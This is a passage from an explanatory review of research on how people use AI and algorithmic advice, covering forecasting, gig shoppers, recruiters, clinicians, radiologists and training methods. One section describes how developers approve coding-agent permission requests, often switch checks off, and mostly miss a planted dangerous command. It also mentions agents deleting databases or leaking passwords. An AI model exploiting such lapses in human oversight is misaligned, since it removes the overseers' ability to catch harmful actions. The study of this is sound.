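To see why it goes wrong, suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. The manager knows that one is trending, which will add 40 sales, but knows nothing special about the other. The manager also interprets past sales less accurately than the algorithm, which makes the manager's forecasts for both products 10 too low.

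| Product | Algorithm | Manager alone | Half-and-half average | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trending | 100 | 130 | 115 | 140 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

For the trending product, the average discards half of what the manager knows, which is over-reliance. For the ordinary product, it keeps half of the manager's mistake, which is under-reliance. The errors of 25 and 5 add up to 30.

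No other fixed weight does well either. The errors add up to 20 if the manager always ignores the algorithm and 40 if the manager always copies it. Using the manager's forecast for the trending product and the algorithm's for the ordinary one reduces the total to 10. If the manager starts from the algorithm's forecast and adds the 40 sales from the trend, there is no error. Advice to trust the algorithm more, or less, for both products therefore doesn't solve the problem.

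In the first experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, online participants predicted demand for 20 products while they could see the algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

Balakrishnan, in *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, suggests that the habit comes from how people take advice from one another. Someone who trusts an adviser tends to weigh all of the adviser's suggestions heavily. That works tolerably well with an adviser who is about equally good at everything, but badly with an AI that does well on some cases and fails on others that look just as easy.

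The finding also makes the weight of advice harder to interpret. Someone who ignores most of the advice and adopts the rest completely may be inattentive, as Love and colleagues warned. But if the advice they ignore is about products they have private information on, they are doing better than someone who carefully moves halfway toward the advice every time. An experiment can distinguish inattention from the use of private information only if it records what the participant knew about each case.

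### Getting people to adjust only for what they know

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. One is feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses but not how it combines them, so it also works when nobody can inspect the algorithm's inner workings. A manager who learns that the algorithm uses price, season and past sales can work out that it has no data on the social media trend. In the second experiment, feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%.

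Their other remedy changes how people use that knowledge. In the third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging, start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information. Error fell by 34%. Balakrishnan reports that this was a 21% improvement over feature transparency alone. If both figures come from the same experiment, transparency by itself reduced error there by about 16%, compared with 25% before. This suggests that the benefit of knowing the algorithm's inputs varies even between similar groups doing similar tasks.

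*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, an earlier study of forecasting, explains why adjusting should beat averaging. It compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking them only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for their private information. Because people are inconsistent, a complete forecast contains random errors in how they handle the data the algorithm already has. Asking only for the adjustment leaves those errors out. The manager in the example would report "plus 40" instead of the faulty 130 or 90.

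The researchers proved that the advantage grows as people make larger random errors in using the shared data, and shrinks as they make larger random errors in using their private information. A perfectly consistent person would do equally well either way. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. The approach is therefore better suited to people who know one solid fact that the algorithm lacks than to people who have only a vague feeling about the market.

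People may also have trouble recognizing cases that an algorithm can't handle well. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a later study by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong, examines outliers, which are cases unlike the data from which the AI learned. A combination of warnings and endorsements brought participants' predictions 49% closer to the best possible prediction. This figure isn't comparable to the 34%, because prediction error normally includes surprises that nobody could have foreseen and that no help can remove.

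The rule of adjusting only for private information could help people in a hurry. It removes the need to make a complete forecast, which is most of the work, and directs their remaining attention to the one thing the algorithm can't supply. It could also backfire. A hurried manager who doesn't stop to think about trends will find nothing to adjust for and accept the algorithm's figure, neglecting the details of the case. These forecasting experiments compared ways of using an algorithm but didn't vary time pressure, so they don't show which effect is larger.

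### What simulated customers leave out

Participants in the queue experiment recommended jokes under pressure but had little information that their algorithm lacked, while those in the forecasting experiments had private information but no line of people waiting. Having both pressure and private information is common at work and probably the most dangerous combination. If a high load leads staff to send the algorithm's choice by default, as it did with the jokes, they won't use what they know about the case. A joke experiment would test this directly if the customer sometimes mentioned disliking lawyer jokes and only the participant could hear it.

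Simulated customers also don't come back, whereas real customers who get a bad answer often rejoin the queue to complain or ask again. In the earlier example of a desk with a 6-second service time and arrivals every 8 seconds, each customer spent 24 seconds on average waiting and being served. If one customer in ten had to come back, that would rise to 36 seconds per visit. When mistakes create more work, carelessly accepting advice saves less time than it appears to, and the joke experiment left this out.

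Response speed also has no effect on simulated customers, except through the bonus. The special issue's editors describe a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas on a meal delivery platform, where AI-written suggestions helped customer service agents reply faster. Customers who had already dealt with a chatbot became unhappy with the quick replies because they suspected they were still talking to one.

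The participants differ from experienced staff. The joke recommenders were probably mostly students, since the closing questionnaire asked for their major, and they worked for 25 minutes over a video call. They had no reputation to protect and no supervisor to ask why they had followed or overruled the algorithm. Their algorithm also stayed the same throughout. Keppler points out that generative AI tools change constantly and are often inconsistent, which makes it harder to build the kind of trust that let participants speed up.

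Experience may matter even more in forecasting. Online participants know only what the researcher tells them about a product, whereas a manager who has sold car parts for years has learned which hunches tend to be right. The special issue includes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues in an American chain of car parts shops, where letting people adjust the inputs to the inventory algorithm's forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. They also found that forecast accuracy alone was a poor guide to profit, so a remedy that reduces prediction error by a third might help a business more or less than that figure suggests, depending on which products the remaining errors affect.

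## Evidence from workplaces

Studies of people doing their own work are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but they give researchers less control. An employer may let researchers randomly assign who gets an AI, but will rarely let them randomly assign how busy people are. Workplace studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of AI advice than about the effects of time pressure.

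### Grocery shoppers

Instacart pays freelance shoppers to collect groceries that customers order online. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine (2026) tested a tool that predicts where each product is in the store, shows it on a map and can suggest a route. They chose at random which shoppers got the tool. Nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 American stores took part, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026).

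Shoppers with the tool collected their items 3.29% faster, which saves about a minute on a trip of roughly half an hour. Their refund rate, which rises when shoppers can't find things, fell by 3.83%, or about a quarter of a percentage point. These averages conceal large differences:

| | Change in time per trip | Change in refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 34 seconds less | −0.15 points |
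| High workload | 105 seconds less | −0.40 points |
| Orders with few product categories | 35 seconds less | −0.16 points |
| Orders with many product categories | 88 seconds less | −0.33 points |
| Less experienced shoppers | 23 seconds more | −0.11 points (not significant) |
| More experienced shoppers | 134 seconds less | −0.32 points |

Experience here means the number of trips a shopper had made to that store before the experiment. In a more detailed model, the tool slowed down shoppers who had made fewer than about 35 trips to a store, or fewer than about 20 if the order was complex. It slowed newcomers because they relied on it more and consulting it takes time, even though regular shoppers, who already know where things are, might seem to need it less.

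Knight and colleagues found that the tool cut picking time by about 3.3% for less skilled shoppers and 2% for more skilled ones, measuring skill by earlier performance. The less skilled shoppers still needed experience to get the full benefit.

*The Impact of AI Technology on the Productivity of Gig Economy Workers* (2023), an earlier version of the research, reported that route guidance made trips longer and that AI brought newcomers closer to experienced shoppers. In the published article, trips with the route switched on were 93 seconds shorter, and it was the newcomers who slowed down. The 93-second difference is weak evidence that the route saves time, because shoppers chose when to switch it on. Knight and colleagues tried to address this by using technical glitches that discouraged shoppers from using the route on their next trip. They call the result only suggestive, since a faulty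 phone can also slow shoppers in other ways.

The workload figures need similar caution, because workload was observed, not assigned. Among shoppers without the tool, busy ones were 84 seconds faster per trip than the others, so many of them may have been practised. The tool helps practised shoppers more, which could explain much of its larger effect at high workload. It also led shoppers to take on 3.16% more work, so it may have changed who counted as busy. The result resembles that of the joke experiment, where the algorithm saved time only under a high load, but it doesn't show that the same shopper gains more from the tool on a busy day than on a quiet one.

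The experiment also provides little evidence about over-reliance, because a shopper who follows a wrong prediction finds the wrong product on the shelf and starts looking elsewhere. Few jobs let people notice and correct a mistake so quickly and easily.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Recruiters rarely find out whether they were right to reject someone. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, solely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

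Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, one that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or an artificial one that was always right. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They all assessed four applications alone, then eight more under their assigned condition, and learned after each of these 12 whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted toward the results.

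| AI's accuracy alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time per application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. This is clearer evidence that the weaker AI slowed people down than that the better AI made them "fall asleep at the wheel", as Dell'Acqua concludes. Recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more sections of each application. They may have spent the extra ten seconds weighing the advice, as probably happened with the joke recommenders.

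The difference in accuracy between the two groups was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The experiment is fairly good evidence that an AI's quality changes how long people take, but poor evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that both groups should have been compared with the AI working alone. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right about 74% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Those with the 75% accurate AI were as accurate as the AI alone. On these figures, an employer that wanted accuracy would use the better AI without recruiters.

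The table allows a rough estimate of what went wrong. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI overruled it in about 26 of every 100 cases. To end up with 74.4% accuracy, they must have corrected a mistake by the AI in about 8 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 18. They caught around half of the AI's mistakes, which suggests they were paying attention, but they rejected too much good advice.

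Collins's objection also exposes a weak assumption in Dell'Acqua's model, which is that people can always find the right answer by spending a fixed amount of effort. People in the model therefore make perfect decisions with a useless AI, because they check everything, and worse decisions with a fairly good one, because they stop checking. Distrusting the AI can only improve their decisions. But the recruiters were only 72% accurate on their own, so extra effort did not guarantee a better decision.

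Still, the objection applies to this task more than to hiring in general. Dell'Acqua told recruiters to ignore everything except mathematics, and they knew little that the AI didn't. A recruiter who can phone a former employer can learn things the AI doesn't know. Dell'Acqua also notes that applicants can tailor their CVs to get past screening software, which is a reason to keep a person involved even when the software is more accurate on past data.

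Collins also questions how Dell'Acqua described the two AIs. Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. They had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy themselves, since in eight practice cases the better AI would make about one mistake and the weaker one two.

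Workload didn't vary between the groups, and there was little time pressure. The recruiters had been hired for an hour, and 44 applications take about 15 minutes at 20 seconds each, so they didn't have to neglect any for lack of time.

### IT staff who turned down good advice

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. When an employee reports a technical problem, support staff search more than 7,000 sets of instructions for the set that solves it, and the search can take half an hour. A new tool listed the sets most likely to work. Once the worker had chosen one and checked its settings, the tool carried out the instructions automatically.

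Each worker normally received four problems to solve by hand and nearly identical versions to solve with the tool. Overall, workers solved about as many problems with the tool as by hand. Those with up to three years of experience did worse with the tool, those with a moderate amount did significantly better, and those with ten years or more did about the same.

The tool's first suggestion was correct about 90% of the time, and the correct instructions were always on its list. Even so, workers often set problems aside without choosing anything, which accounted for 79% of the cases in which they failed to use correct advice.

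Beginners and veterans seem to have set problems aside for different reasons. The problems that beginners set aside took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones they attempted, which suggests that the beginners gave up on hard cases. Veterans set aside problems that were no harder than the rest. In interviews, they said that they would be responsible if an automatic fix brought down a server, and that they couldn't run instructions blindly.

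Veterans may have been right to worry about their real systems, where a bad fix can do much more damage than an unsolved problem. The experiment counted only solved problems, so participants got no credit for caution. Lower stakes could also explain why experience had no downside for Instacart shoppers, who risked only walking to the wrong aisle.

The company couldn't assign experience at random, and it gave senior staff different problems from junior staff. Allen and Choudhury partly addressed this by comparing each person's results with and without the tool, and found the same pattern within the middle grade of staff. Age or habits from older systems could still contribute to the pattern. The study didn't vary workload, and the company set the four-hour limit to avoid significant time pressure. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can neglect good advice even when they have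 time to consider it.

### Doctors and repeated warnings

Hospital and clinic software has warned doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests for decades. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested possible meanings of the term in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The warnings followed fixed rules, so the study is evidence about computer advice in general more than about modern AI.

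Clinicians accepted fewer warnings when more arrived together and when more were repeats. For each additional reminder in the same visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients and visits a clinician handled was not associated with accepting fewer warnings.

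Ancker and colleagues also looked for a gradual loss of sensitivity, in which acceptance of a new reminder starts high and then declines. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't follow that pattern. The results fit better with clinicians having too much to sort through at once, or recognising reminders they had already considered.

The study measured workload and the number of warnings but did not experimentally vary either. A patient who triggers six reminders is probably sicker than one who triggers a single reminder, and the doctor may have something more urgent to deal with, which could explain part of the drop in acceptance. The absence of a link between patient numbers and acceptance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because clinicians who work quickly may take on more patients.

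The records also don't show which warnings doctors should have accepted. A doctor who dismisses a reminder for the fourth time may be neglecting good advice, or may know that the patient has refused the test three times. The share of reminders that were repeats is the more practical finding, because a clinic can remove repeated reminders without first finding out why doctors ignore them.

### Removing a reading from breast screening

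A clinic can also reduce how much attention the work demands by changing what people have to look at. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared this with having an AI first score each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

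The AI replaced most of the second readings, but a person still read every mammogram. Interim results showed a 44% cut in the number of readings. For every 100 women, that means 112 readings instead of 200, so roughly 88 women had only one reading.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common with the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

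Suppose 100 women in the ordinary group had cancer, of whom 74 were found at screening and 26 later. In an AI group of the same size, 12% fewer late diagnoses would mean about 23, and a detection rate of 80.5% would then mean about 95 cancers found at screening. Screening with the AI would find about 21 more cancers but prevent only about 3 late diagnoses. Some of the other 18 may be cancers found years early, which could save lives, and some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish between them.

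Still, the trial is the strongest evidence here that AI can reduce work without making people miss more. This is probably partly because the second radiologist was assigned the mammograms that the AI scored as most likely to show cancer, and people are better at finding things that aren't rare. Keeping both readings and adding the AI's advice to each would have given the radiologists more to consider.

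The trial randomized the screening procedure, and workload fell as a result. It can't show whether radiologists detected more cancers because of the AI's marks, because of the risk scores, or because they had fewer mammograms to read. It also didn't compare busy radiologists with less busy ones.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Software developers increasingly work with AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own and ask permission before certain steps, such as deleting files or installing programs. Each request is a small piece of AI advice that the developer accepts or rejects. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

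An approval rate of 97% doesn't show how closely people were reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who studies every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them, while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, either. A plan contains more to disagree with, and a developer may reject a safe one because they want something different.

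The rate also excludes every action that never produced a request. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

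Measuring attention requires knowing which requests people should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The researchers had made sure that nothing harmful could happen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, and the rest would have let it run.

Anthropic published the figures to promote an automatic check as a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers would be at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious. Even if developers at work caught such commands three times as often, they would miss more than half of them.

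Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests, so by then the testers were treating dangerous commands almost like routine ones. This looks like automation complacency developing within a session, but differences between people could explain part of the decline. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests than those who stop to read, so hasty testers may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Placing the dangerous command at a random point, and comparing only testers who went on to reach 50 requests, would settle this.

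Many developers seem to let the agent proceed and then judge the result. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. Judging the result afterward can be a sensible way to save attention when mistakes are easy to undo, but it offers little protection against an agent that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of such actions may never appear in the code that the developer reviews.

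Frequent objections don't guarantee careful review of the code either. In *SWE-chat*'s sessions, users objected about as often when the agent wrote all of the code as when they shared the writing. But the agent's code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for code written jointly. The developers chose how to work, so the kind of project may explain some of that difference. Almost any user will object when a program visibly fails, but a security flaw can go unnoticed in a program that does everything its user asked for.

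## Experiments on teaching people to use AI advice

An employer whose staff approve dangerous commands, or set aside fixes that would have worked, will probably think of training them. But training can change how much people trust an AI without improving their judgment of its advice. Take the earlier worked example, with a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, and suppose the person starts by switching to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong. Training could then have either of these effects:

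| | Switches to right advice (RAIR) | Refuses wrong advice (RSR) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| After learning to trust the AI more | 70% | 30% | 77% |
| After learning to tell right advice from wrong | 70% | 70% | 83% |

People can become more accurate by following a good AI adviser more often or by learning to tell its right advice from its wrong advice, but only people who can tell the difference do better than the AI alone. A rise in accuracy after training may therefore mean only that people follow the AI more often. None of the experiments below set out to put people under time pressure.

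### Teaching methods from cognitive load theory

A beginner who works on a problem unaided uses much of their working memory searching for the next step, which leaves little for learning from the result. Cognitive load theory therefore recommends starting with worked examples, problems with every step of the solution written out. In 1985 Sweller and Cooper found that students who studied worked examples in algebra later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised solving problems. The advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure.

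Once learners can follow a full solution, the teacher gradually withdraws support. The next example might leave the last step blank, and the one after that the last two steps, until learners solve the whole problem themselves. According to the theory, learners should also study the parts of a complicated procedure separately before combining them.

Guidance that helps novices can hinder experts. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Experts can already recall the procedure from long-term memory as a single item. A step-by-step explanation makes them read what they already know and compare it with their own method, which takes up working memory without teaching them anything.

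People who use AI advice need to understand both the task and the AI. An experienced radiologist already knows what a tumour looks like, but may know nothing about where the AI goes wrong. A trainee needs to learn both, and may struggle to do so at once. One course for all staff would therefore probably suit few of them.

A worked example about AI advice might show a scan, the AI's finding, an expert's reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and the final diagnosis. The experiments below mostly have learners answer first instead, and then find out whether they were right. Cognitive load theory implies that this method should be reserved for learners who already have some skill.

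### Lessons about where the AI fails

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used selected examples to teach people where an AI fails. The task was to answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so there was a definite lesson to learn. Training consisted of nine examples. With invented details, one of them might go as follows:

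1. The screen shows a passage about a singer and asks when she released her first album.
2. The learner can type an answer or press a button to let the AI answer, without seeing what the AI would say. The learner types "1987".
3. The screen reveals that 1987 is correct and that the AI's answer was 1991.
4. The learner sees two more passages, one that the same lesson covers and one that falls just outside it, along with ten words typical of the passages it covers.
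5. The learner writes down a rule, such as "The AI is bad at questions about musicians". The rule stays on the screen during the later test.

An algorithm chose the examples to prevent as many mistakes as possible, on the assumption that people judge a new case by the most similar ones they remember.

In the test, 50 trained people each answered 15 new questions, and could again hand a question to the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 people had no training but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below range from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers that share some words with the correct one.

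| | Trained | Untrained, but could see the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that training helped people know when to answer for themselves, but not when to leave a question to the AI. The AI alone scored 46.7 on the test, so someone who left questions to it at random would score about 47 on those questions. The trained group scored only four points higher on the questions they left to it. They relied on the AI slightly more than the untrained group did, but had learned little about which questions it could answer.

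Half of the trained group wrote accurate rules and scored nine points higher overall than the other half. Most of their advantage came from questions they answered themselves, where they scored 73.9 against 60.6. On questions they left to the AI, the scores were 53.4 and 50.0. The difference doesn't show that the rules helped, because people who work out the right rule may simply be more careful readers.

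The lesson was also hard to find, even though this AI's mistakes depended entirely on the topic. In a third group, which trained on examples with highlighted words but without the similar passages or the list of typical words, only 14 of 50 people wrote accurate rules. A real AI's mistakes rarely follow such a simple pattern.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment in which the researchers supplied the rules themselves. Participants decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers used an algorithm to find groups of cases in which people tended to rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or failed to when they should. A language model then described each group in a phrase such as "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night". In each lesson,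 learners judged one photograph with the AI's help, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the rule for photographs of that kind. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

People who took the lessons were right on 82.6% of new photographs, compared with 77.2% for people who used the AI without them (p = 0.042). They also more often used the button that accepts the AI's answer, on 25.5% of photographs compared with 16.5%. Greater reliance can't explain the gain in accuracy. The AI alone and people alone were each right about 79% of the time, so accepting the AI's answer more often at random would have left accuracy at about that level.

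The lessons therefore seem to have made people better at choosing when to use the AI, though they may instead have made people better at spotting traffic lights. Another group practised with feedback on a different selection of photographs but saw no rules, and was right 80.4% of the time. Practice may account for about three of the five percentage points gained, and the remaining difference between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance. But even the people without lessons had read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, so the gain came on top of some basic instruction.

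The same method had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. People using GPT-3.5 were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them, and they relied on it equally often. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell when to doubt GPT-3.5 because its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty.

Showing the recommendations during the test is no substitute for teaching them beforehand. Without the lessons, people who saw a recommendation to use or ignore GPT-3.5 beside its answer were right only 69.8% of the time and took six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy may be due to chance, but the extra text clearly took time to read.

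### Learning when to ask for help

People can also use an AI well without knowing its particular weaknesses, if they know which cases they can't handle alone. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time. In one experiment, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and in another, 32 judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Working alone, they were right on about 90% of the easier images but barely better than chance on the harder ones, so the best strategy was to ignore the algorithm on easier images and follow it on harder ones.

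Students mostly did this without further teaching. On harder images, the advice raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 for dots. But they still overruled it too often, and were about 60% accurate when always following it would have made them 70% accurate.

In the next experiment, 162 students judged which way dots were moving, and had to press a key and wait one second if they wanted advice. Liang and colleagues gave all of them practice on 80 easier images, and half of them practice on 80 harder ones as well. The extra practice didn't make students noticeably better at the task, but it showed them where they needed help. In the test, they asked for advice on 40% of harder images, compared with 30% for the other students, while both groups asked on 8% of easier images.

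The improvement was small. A student who gets 53% of harder images right without advice, and follows the algorithm whenever they ask for it, would get 58% right if they asked on 30% of those images, 60% if they asked on 40%, and 70% if they asked every time.

Half of the students also got a summary of their accuracy after each block of images. The summary had no clear effect on average, but among students who had practised only on easier images, it reduced the share of images on which they asked for advice from 24% to 15%. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the summary to track their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

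In the last experiment, the researchers gave about half of 65 students a hint stating the best strategy. Students with the hint asked for advice on 56% of harder images and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups had almost the same accuracy on those images, at 65% and 63%. The students with the hint did pass 65% in more of the test blocks, so it may have saved them some early experimenting. Some students told the researchers they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and telling such people the best strategy will not help much.

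Practice on harder images taught students when to ask for AI advice, but there is no sign that it taught them to judge that advice. On harder images, every group accepted an average of at least 83% of the advice they had asked for, whether it was right or wrong. This was sensible because they couldn't tell whether the advice was right. On easier images, they could see the right answer themselves and overruled some of the wrong advice.

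The dots also made it obvious which images were hard. At work, people often make mistakes on cases that look easy, and practice won't teach them to ask for help with those cases unless they find out they were wrong.

### Experiencing the AI's failures

Another way to teach people that an AI makes mistakes is to show them some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 participants, who operated a simulated industrial control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended responses, and participants could check its diagnosis against other information before accepting it. During training, some participants saw a few wrong diagnoses and others saw none.

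The researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis a participant looked at. This measure, which the study of nurses and misleading predictions lacked, shows directly whether people are neglecting the case. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked significantly more, but participants in general still checked less than they should have, and the training did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. Those who followed one tended to have checked very little, but many people who checked too little did not follow one.

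Seeing failures therefore made people check more, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers could measure checking on every diagnosis, but wrong diagnoses were rare, so a study of 24 people could provide only a little evidence about whether training prevented mistakes.

People may keep using an AI after being shown its mistakes, despite a common worry that they will stop. In the moving-dots experiment, Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who had asked for advice on at least one easier image early in the test, where they could see whether it was right. Even students who had seen only mistakes kept asking for advice on harder images. They knew in advance that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time, so the mistakes were no surprise.

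If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, trainees whose course includes only typical cases may never see it fail. Including many more failures will give them practice in catching mistakes, but may make them too suspicious of the AI unless the teacher explains how rare failures are.

### Practice with and without feedback

In some jobs, such as child-maltreatment screening, nobody can say for certain whether the AI's advice was right. A screening worker reads a report about a family, sees an AI's risk score and decides whether the agency should investigate. The tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the child will be placed in foster care within two years, which is not the same as whether the family needs attention now. The agency also often doesn't learn what happened to families it didn't investigate.

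In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Kawakami and colleagues studied training for this work in a randomized online experiment. Novices practised on many cases in quick succession, with nothing at stake. With practice, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their explanations show that they drew on the written accounts in the reports, which the AI had no access to. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly encouraged forecasters to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked.

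The novices used details of the case to decide when to disagree with the AI, rather than just trusting it more or less overall. But experienced workers can share the same mistakes, so resembling them doesn't mean the novices were right. The experiment can't show whether the novices became better at telling good advice from bad.

In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people decided from details such as age, education and occupation whether a person earned more than $80,000. They did 10 practice cases and then 40 for money, and found out after each case whether they had been right. The experiment tested what happens when people also get information about the AI's reliability. It can't show what feedback adds, because every participant received feedback.

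One group worked without an AI. The others saw predictions from an AI that was right in 80% of the 40 cases. Of these, one group saw only the prediction, and another also learned in advance that the AI was 80% accurate. A third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and a fourth saw how accurate it was for similar people. In four of the AI's eight mistakes, the confidence and accuracy figures were low, as they should have been, and in the other four they were misleadingly high.

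This table compares the odds that people followed the AI with the odds in the group that saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Information about the AI | AI right | AI wrong, figures low | AI wrong, figures high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in each prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
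| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People who learned only the AI's overall accuracy followed its advice somewhat more, but there was no sign that they became more selective about which advice they followed. People who saw a separate accuracy figure for each case accepted more good advice, and they rejected more bad advice when the figure was low. When the figure was high, they accepted more bad advice than people who saw no figure, so they became better at telling good advice from bad only where the figure correctly separated the two.

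The group that saw confidence for each case was right 82.5% of the time, and the group that saw accuracy for each case was right 81.5% of the time, both slightly better than the AI. The group that saw only the prediction was right 79.0% of the time, so finding out the answer to every case had not taught them to do better than the AI. People without an AI were right 78.0% of the time, but Behzad and colleagues recruited them separately, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

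*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback about trust, whereas the feedback in *Beyond Predictions* was about the answer. Participants managed missions for uncrewed vehicles and had to agree or disagree with automated advice. In an earlier experiment with this kind of task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, each mission offered two vehicles that could travel to a search area, and the automation recommended one. A map showed each vehicle's route and conditions that might affect it.

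In the 2025 study, participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate. These messages did not make them more accurate in accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. A more transparent display did, and it also improved decision times and lowered perceived workload.

A likely reason is that the message encouraged more effort but gave no guidance on what to look for. Someone who misunderstands how wind affects a drone will still misunderstand it on a second look. According to cognitive load theory, the display should work better because it puts the relevant information where people need it, leaving them less to work out.

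In the earlier vehicle experiment, with 131 students, transparency also improved accuracy, but information about the automation's confidence did not. This seems to conflict with the income experiment. The results may differ because people can work out from a map which vehicle is better, so a confidence figure adds little, whereas nobody can work out a stranger's exact income from their age and education. Pooled results on feedback cover many more tasks, so they give a better idea of its average effect than any of these experiments.

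### Judging one's own ability

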